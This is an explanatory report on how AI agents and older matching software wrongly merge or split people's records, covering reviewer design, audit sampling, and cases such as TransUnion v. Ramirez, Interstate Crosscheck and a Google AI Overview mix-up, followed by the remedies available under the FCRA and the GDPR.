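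Reviewers don't need to see every detail. In several experiments, researchers replaced parts of the records with symbols that show whether two values agree or how they differ. In *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data*, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 74.5% when the symbols replaced all the data. But *An effective privacy enhanced interface to support record linkage decisions* reports no significant difference in accuracy or time between people who saw everything and people who saw 30% of the data.

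In the 2019 experiment, Kum and colleagues hid all the data at first and let participants click to reveal the details they wanted. They measured exposure with a score that rises more when someone opens a rare name than a common one. The score reached 7.85%, compared with 100% when all the data was open, and the quality of decisions hardly changed. At the two sites with real records, reviewers opened first names and email addresses most often.

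Reviewers also need information that isn't in either record. If they see two Maria Garcias in one city, they need to know how many other customers have that name. The software at the two sites used icons to label names as unique, rare, common or highly common, but Kum and colleagues found that some reviewers had trouble interpreting the icons. A count, such as "37 other customers have this name", might be clearer.

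The reviewer should also see the other candidates. A record for "J. Garcia" seems to match Julia's until the reviewer sees Jorge's. Gupta and colleagues recommend showing records that staff have already matched to the same person, because a former address or phone number may explain why two records differ.

### When the agent gives its verdict first

An agent that asks for approval usually presents a conclusion, such as "These two records are the same person because they have the same name and city and no conflicting details." For the two Maria Garcias, the stated reasons are true, but they leave out that the records have almost no details to compare. A reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion before looking at the records may look for confirmation instead of checking what is missing.

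None of the record-matching experiments above compared reviewers who saw a machine's verdict with reviewers who didn't. The closest evidence comes from face matching. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged whether two photos showed the same person, with masks covering part of the face. They also saw an algorithm's verdict and, in some groups, how accurate the algorithm was.

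People in the "95-Algorithm" group were apparently told that the algorithm was 95% accurate. They wrongly judged 32% of the pairs showing different people to be the same person when the algorithm's verdict was "same", compared with 21% when it was "different". They also recognised slightly more of the true matches after a verdict of "same" (67% against 61%), and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A verdict of "same" mainly made people more willing to answer "same", which is a problem when a false merge does far more harm than a false split. In the "65-Algorithm" group, the gap in false matches was smaller (29% against 24%) and could be due to chance.

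The experiment didn't test written reasons, and a fluent explanation from a language model could have a stronger or weaker effect. A cautious firm can have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's. If the two disagree, another person can look at the pair of records.

### Wrong matches that never reach a reviewer

Reviewers usually see only pairs of records that score near a threshold. *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, a pilot study from South Africa, tested sending the 5% to 20% of pairs just above and below the threshold to two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. A false match with a very high score never reaches reviewers this way. The records of the two Khalid Mehmoods, which scored 0.98 as a pair, would probably have bypassed review at a firm that merged automatically above 0.95.

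Lam and colleagues show how many errors lie outside the uncertain range. They scored about 478,000 pairs from their test file with Splink, sorted them into ten bands by score, and compared the scores with the known answers. The table shows the five highest bands.

| Average score in the band | Pairs | Share that were true matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 53,107 | 71.4% |
| 0.15 | 52,566 | 72.5% |
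| 0.71 | 46,281 | 89.2% |
| 0.98 | 45,819 | 98.2% |
| 1.00 (rounded) | 45,182 | 99.99% |

The scores in the 0.98 band were accurate on average, but about 840 pairs in the band were false matches. If a firm merged every pair in the band automatically, no reviewer would see any of the false matches. A random check of 500 pairs from the band would find about nine of them.

The low scores were far less accurate. About a quarter of the true matches were in the six lowest bands, where the average score was 0.02 or less. A program that automatically rejected these pairs would leave tens of thousands of false splits that reviewers never saw, so random checks should include rejected pairs as well as accepted merges.

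Lam and colleagues propose sampling from every band, with larger samples where precision matters most. In simulations, they tested one plan covering 23% of the pairs and another covering 7%. In the 0.98 band, the estimated share of true matches was off by about half a percentage point under both plans. In the middle bands, the errors were roughly twice as large under the smaller plan. Even the smaller plan required 34,263 reviews, or 571 hours at a minute each. A firm that only wanted to check its automatic merges could sample far fewer pairs.

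The simulations assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, but when false merges are rare, even a few reviewer mistakes can greatly inflate the estimated error rate. If 1.8% of a firm's merges are false and a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones, the firm will estimate that nearly 4% are false. A second person should therefore confirm each rejection before the firm changes its threshold.

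According to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024), Statistics Canada estimates the accuracy of its links mainly by having people inspect a random sample of pairs, typically grouped by match weight. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study from Rio de Janeiro, two people who had not done the original review checked samples that included automatically accepted matches. They could see each pair's existing status, so they may have agreed with it too readily.

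### Whom should the agent ask?

An agent that is unsure whether two records belong to the same person can ask a data steward (the employee responsible for keeping the database accurate), its user or the customer.

| Person asked | What they know | What they may not know | What the question can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | Which customer they have in mind | That another customer has the same name | Details of a customer they don't deal with |
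| A data steward | Both records, their sources and the firm's matching rules | Anything missing from the database | Both customers' details |
| The person described | Her own addresses, phone numbers and orders | That the other record exists | The other woman's details, if the agent reads them out |

The user is the easiest person to ask, and often the best source when the task concerns one customer. A salesperson who spoke to Maria Garcia yesterday may know that she lives on Elm Street. But a user who asked the agent to clean up the whole database has probably met few of the people in it, and if asked to approve 214 merges at once, may be tempted to click "yes" without checking them.

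A data steward can look up old orders, see which system each record came from and apply the same standard to every pair. But if the firm has only the two Maria Garcia records, the steward can't get beyond the 80% probability either and should leave the pair undecided. Kum and colleagues also point out that reviewers can come across data about people they know, such as co-workers. Their software keeps sensitive information separate from the details used for matching. A steward comparing the two Marias doesn't need to see how much one of them owes.

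The customer can often settle the question, but the agent has to ask without revealing the other record. If it reads the first woman the phone number from the second record and asks, "Is this your phone number?", it may give her a stranger's number. Asking whether she has an unpaid invoice reveals less, but it still suggests that someone with her name owes money. The agent should ask an open question, such as "Which phone number do you use with us?", and compare the answer privately, as the street check does with addresses.

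A matching phone number is stronger evidence than a different one. If she gives the number on the second record, the records almost certainly belong to one woman, unless two people share the phone, as José Garcia and his son might. If she gives a different number, there may be two women, or she may have changed her number. She may also have a reason to give the wrong answer if the second record contains a debt or a large refund.

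The firm can mark the two records as undecided and wait to ask until either woman next gets in touch, because an unexpected email asking customers to confirm their personal details looks like fraud and many will ignore it. When the second Maria phones about her invoice, the staff member can ask which email address she uses for online orders. This adds a few seconds to the call and doesn't tell her that another Maria Garcia may exist.

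## Who is harmed, and what can they demand?

A person can lose a purchase, a vote, a job or the right medical treatment because of a wrong match. The best-documented cases come from older software with fixed rules, because lawsuits and public records exposed how it worked. They show what happens to people when someone acts on a bad match, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI agents make one.

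### Flagged as a terrorist by first and last name

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. The dealership ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

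TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). If 50 people in TransUnion's files share the name of someone on the list, at most one of them can be that person, so at least 49 of the 50 alerts are wrong. But doing business with anyone on the list is generally illegal, so a car dealer who sees an alert has a strong reason to refuse the sale.

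TransUnion already knew about the problem from an earlier case, which Justice Thomas describes in his dissent. It had matched Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944, to Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. Comparing birth dates would have ruled out the match. Cortez tried to have the alert removed, but TransUnion kept it in place for years. She sued in 2005, and a jury awarded her $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages.

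Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them about $7,337, or more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled 5–4 that most of the group couldn't claim damages in federal court.

The majority held that a person who sues for damages in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, even if the defendant broke a law that gives her the right to sue. Physical and financial harm count, as do some others, such as damage to a reputation or the disclosure of private information. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people, which the Court held was a harm much like defamation. The alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in TransUnion's files, which the Court compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in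 a desk drawer. At the appeals court's rate per person, the 1,853 would receive about $9 million in total, compared with $40 million for all 8,185.

The 6,332 people argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports at other times, since their claims covered 46 months. The Court called this a serious argument but required proof. It also noted that there was no evidence they even knew about the alerts. This is a problem for anyone in a wrongly merged record, because she can't collect evidence of a harm she doesn't know about. The ruling still allows a court order to prevent an imminent and substantial future harm, but she would need to know about the record to ask for one.

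If an agent emails the second Maria Garcia's invoice to the first, an outsider has seen it, so the second woman has a much stronger claim than the 6,332 did. Her claim is less clear if the agent only reads the merged record. Ramirez argued that TransUnion had also published the alerts to its own employees and to the companies that printed its letters. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because it was raised too late and partly because there was no evidence that anyone had read the files rather than merely processed them. The Court didn't have to decide whether an AI model that takes in a record is reading it or processing it.

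### Same name, same birth date, different voters

Adding a birth date to the name helps tell people apart, but it isn't always enough. In the Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of US states shared their voter rolls to find registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and birth date. In 2012, the program checked more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

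For *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues obtained the lists of paired voter registrations that Crosscheck sent to Iowa, with 100,140 pairs before the 2012 election and 139,333 before the 2014 election. Where both states had the voter's Social Security number, the lists also showed whether the last four digits matched. Two different people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so a match shows fairly reliably that a pair describes one person, and a mismatch that it describes two.

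Goel and colleagues estimate that 99.5% of the matched pairs in which both registrations were used to vote in 2012 were two different people. In the earlier example, the same agreement in a file of a million records meant a 98.9% probability of a single person. The prior odds were much lower for Crosscheck because it compared tens of millions of records and very few people vote in two states, so nearly all the matching votes were coincidences.

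Name and birth date were more useful for finding people who had two registrations, but officials still had to decide which one to cancel. An Indiana law required registrars to cancel the Indiana registration if the matching one in the other state was newer. Goel and colleagues tested this rule on about 26,000 pairs they could identify as duplicates. In fewer than 10 pairs, both registrations had been used to vote, while in more than 2,500, only the older one had. They estimate that for every double vote it prevented, the rule would cancel more than 300 registrations used to cast seemingly legitimate votes.

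The records in these 26,000 pairs were correctly matched, but the survivorship rule chose the wrong one to keep. An agent that follows Salesforce's example request to "delete the older copies" could make the same mistake and remove the record a customer still uses. The 300-to-1 ratio is an estimate of what the rule would do, not a count of voters who actually lost their registrations.

Writing in the wrong row can also make an innocent person look guilty. In 2004, the mother of Charles R. Jeter Jr., a state representative in North Carolina, signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. Public records then showed that he had voted in both states. Goel and colleagues estimate that about one in 4,000 votes in 2012 was a double vote if the voting records contain no errors like this. But if clerks wrongly marked just 1.3% of registrations as having voted,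 that could account for every apparent double vote.

### Mixed patient records

A hospital overlay can cause physical harm. A doctor who reads another patient's test results or drug list in a chart may prescribe the wrong treatment, while the other patient's doctor works without that information. An injury caused this way would easily meet the Supreme Court's test for concrete harm, but the patient would still have to trace it to the record. Hospitals may also have trouble tracing it. If a nurse gives a drug that was listed in the wrong patient's chart, the nurse may report a medication error, and a count of such reports would include the injury without linking it to the overlay.

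### A musician and another man's convictions

The clearest reported case of an AI system joining two people's histories involves Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler. According to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), organisers cancelled a December concert after seeing a false claim online that he had been convicted of sexual offences. The claim came from a Google AI Overview, a summary that often appears above the search results. The overview had confused MacIsaac with another man who had the same last name and a criminal record. CKOM reported that MacIsaac said the false claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada.

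MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He said the summary had also described him as being on the national sex offender registry (105.9 The Region, 2026). He ended the suit on 29 July (The Canadian Press, 2026), so no court ruled on whether Google was responsible. Google did change the results. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* reports that a search for the other man's offences now brings up a warning about the incorrect link.

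The reports and Google's correction are good evidence that the mix-up happened. The AI Overview put a detail about one person in an answer about another, as in the errors that Zhu and colleagues studied, but it didn't merge any records. The case can't show how often this happens, because a well-known musician is far more likely than most people to notice a false summary and get a newspaper to report it.

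An agent could make such an error last longer. If a concert promoter's agent had read the summary and saved it in MacIsaac's contact record, the false claim that he had been convicted would have stayed there after Google corrected its results. The next person to open the record would have seen the claim as the promoter's own information.

### Who gets confused most often?

People with common names are much more likely to match a stranger. By the earlier calculation, a Maria Garcia at Harris Health has about an 11% chance of sharing her birth date with another Maria Garcia there. For someone whose name appears on only ten records, the chance is about 0.04%. Communities where many people share a few surnames therefore face more false merges, even if the matching program applies the same rule to everyone.

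Some first names are also more common among people born at certain times of the year. Goel and colleagues found that many voters named June were born in June, and many named Josefina were born on 19 March, the name day for Josefina. Two women named Josefina are therefore more likely to share a birthday by chance than the usual calculation assumes.

Missing birth dates can have a larger effect, because officials sometimes enter the first of a month when they don't know the real date. About 14% of the 2012 vote records that Goel and colleagues examined listed a birthday on the first of a month, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some refugees and migrants have 1 January as their birthday on all their documents because nobody recorded the day they were born.

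In the earlier example, agreement on a birth date multiplied the odds of a match by 20,805. If both dates are 1 January placeholders, only the year carries information, and agreement multiplies the odds by just 57. In a file of a million records, two records for Maria Garcia with the same placeholder date have about a 20% chance of belonging to the same woman. A program that treats the date as an ordinary birthday would calculate a 98.9% chance and might merge them.

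False splits are more common for other groups, such as women who change their surname when they marry and people whose names can be transliterated in several ways. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that England's standard algorithm for linking hospital admissions missed true matches more often for ethnic minorities, foreign patients, people in deprived areas and people with no fixed address. Overall, it missed 8.6% of true matches in 1998 and 0.4% in 2015, so better data can reduce the problem considerably.

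An average error rate can hide these differences. Suppose a firm has 100,000 customers, and an agent wrongly merges the records of 0.1% of the 95,000 with less common names and 2% of the 5,000 with very common ones. The overall error rate is only about 0.2%, but more than half of the affected customers come from the smaller group. The firm would find this only by measuring errors separately for customers with common names. It could then require stronger evidence before merging their records, although this would leave more of them with split histories.

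### What can the person demand?

A person's rights depend mostly on who holds the record. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers credit bureaus and other companies that compile information about consumers and supply it to third parties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that handle personal data in the EU or sell to people there. The table summarises the main rights under each law.

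| Demand | US credit bureau, under the FCRA | Firm covered by the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| See the record | Everything in her file, on request | A copy of her personal data |
| Correct an error | An investigation, usually within 30 days | Correction without undue delay, and a reply usually within a month |
| Tell others about the correction | Recent recipients whom she names | Every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
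| Compensation | Her actual losses, or $100 to $1,000 if the violation was wilful, plus possible punitive damages | Financial or other damage that she can prove |

### Disputing a credit report

The FCRA requires a credit bureau to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports. A bureau that mixes up two people despite careful matching may not have broken the law, so the dispute is often about which details the bureau compared.

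In 2021, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the credit bureaus, advised in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that a company matching people by name alone is not using reasonable procedures. The agency withdrew this opinion and 66 other documents on 12 May 2025. In its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it said that it now generally avoids issuing guidance and will review whether to reinstate some of what it withdrew. It did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

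The withdrawal didn't change the FCRA, and people can still argue in court that name-only matching is unreasonable. Cortez won her case before the opinion existed. But credit bureaus now have less reason to expect the CFPB to act against them.

States may not be able to fill the gap. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) interprets the FCRA as generally overriding state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. It replaced a 2022 interpretation that the agency had withdrawn. Courts can disagree with this reading, but a state that required a birth date for every match could expect a legal challenge.

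A dispute can also fail because of the merge. Suppose the firm reports the unpaid invoice to a credit bureau as the first Maria Garcia's debt. A lender turns her down and tells her which bureau supplied the report, so she disputes the debt with the bureau. The bureau asks the firm to check it. An employee or an agent opens the merged record, sees her email address next to the invoice and confirms that she owes the money. To catch the mistake, the firm has to look at the original order or the history of the merge.

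The FCRA doesn't give her a similar right to correct the firm's own customer database. A company's records of its dealings with customers generally aren't consumer reports, so the accuracy rule for credit bureaus doesn't apply to them. Other US laws cover particular kinds of record, such as medical files, and some states give consumers a right to correct personal data that businesses hold. Her rights depend on where she lives and what kind of business made the mistake.

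### Correcting a record under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to an ordinary customer database. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A firm must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and it must be able to show that it complies. Compliance is hard to show if an agent merges records without keeping its evidence.

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. The first Maria can demand that the firm remove the invoice and the other woman's phone number from her record, and Article 18 lets her ask it to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks her claim. The right to have data completed may help someone whose history is split across two records.

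Once the firm has corrected the record, Article 19 requires it to inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the firm passed the invoice to a debt collector, it has to tell the collector about the correction. It must also tell Maria who received the data if she asks.

These rights work best for someone who already suspects a mistake, and the second Maria may not know that the first received her invoice. The GDPR requires firms to report many data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of them, but firms generally have to tell the people affected only if the breach puts those people at high risk. A regulator might well treat the misdirected email as a breach, but revealing a small unpaid bill may not be serious enough to require the firm to tell the second Maria.

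Even asking to see the record can disclose another person's data. If the first Maria requests a copy of her data and the firm exports the merged record, she will receive the second woman's phone number and debt details. The right to a copy isn't supposed to harm other people's rights, but a firm that believes there is only one Maria has no reason to remove the second woman's data. It could reduce this risk by checking for signs of a false merge before it responds.

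People can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss. As in Ramirez's case, a violation alone is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that claimants must also prove they suffered damage, however minor.

### Who answers for the agent's merge?

An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or make it correct a record. Under the GDPR, the main responsibility lies with the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a firm tells an agent to clean up its customer database, the firm is normally the controller, and the two Marias can send their demands to it. The firm can't refuse those demands on the grounds that the agent chose which records to merge.

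The company that supplies the agent is often a *processor*, which handles data on the firm's behalf. A processor can also owe compensation if it broke the rules for processors or ignored the firm's lawful instructions. But "clean up the duplicates" is vague, so it may be hard to say whether an agent that merged two women's records followed the instruction or went beyond it. If the supplier uses the records for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. The firm and its supplier can agree by contract who ultimately pays, but this doesn't take away the two women's rights.

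US law has no single rule of this kind. Someone harmed by a merge might sue the firm, the supplier or both for negligence or defamation, and a court would have to decide which of them should have prevented the error. MacIsaac made a related argument in his lawsuit. According to CKOM, he argued that Google "should not have lesser liability" because the false statements came from software rather than a human spokesperson. He ended the suit, so the court never ruled on that argument.

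The law is least clear about private contact lists. Suppose a man asks an agent to tidy the contacts on his phone, and it merges the entries for two friends who are both called Maria Garcia. He then messages one about her illness, and the message reaches the other. The FCRA doesn't apply, because his address book isn't a consumer report. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, so neither friend can use Article 16 to make him correct his contacts.

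The exemption may not protect the agent's supplier. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. That clearly affects how a supplier must store and protect the contacts, but it leaves open whether the supplier is responsible for a merge that the man requested. The exemption also doesn't cover the man if his list isn't purely personal. A self-employed plumber who keeps friends and customers in one address book is the controller of his customers' details and has to correct them if his agent mixes them up.
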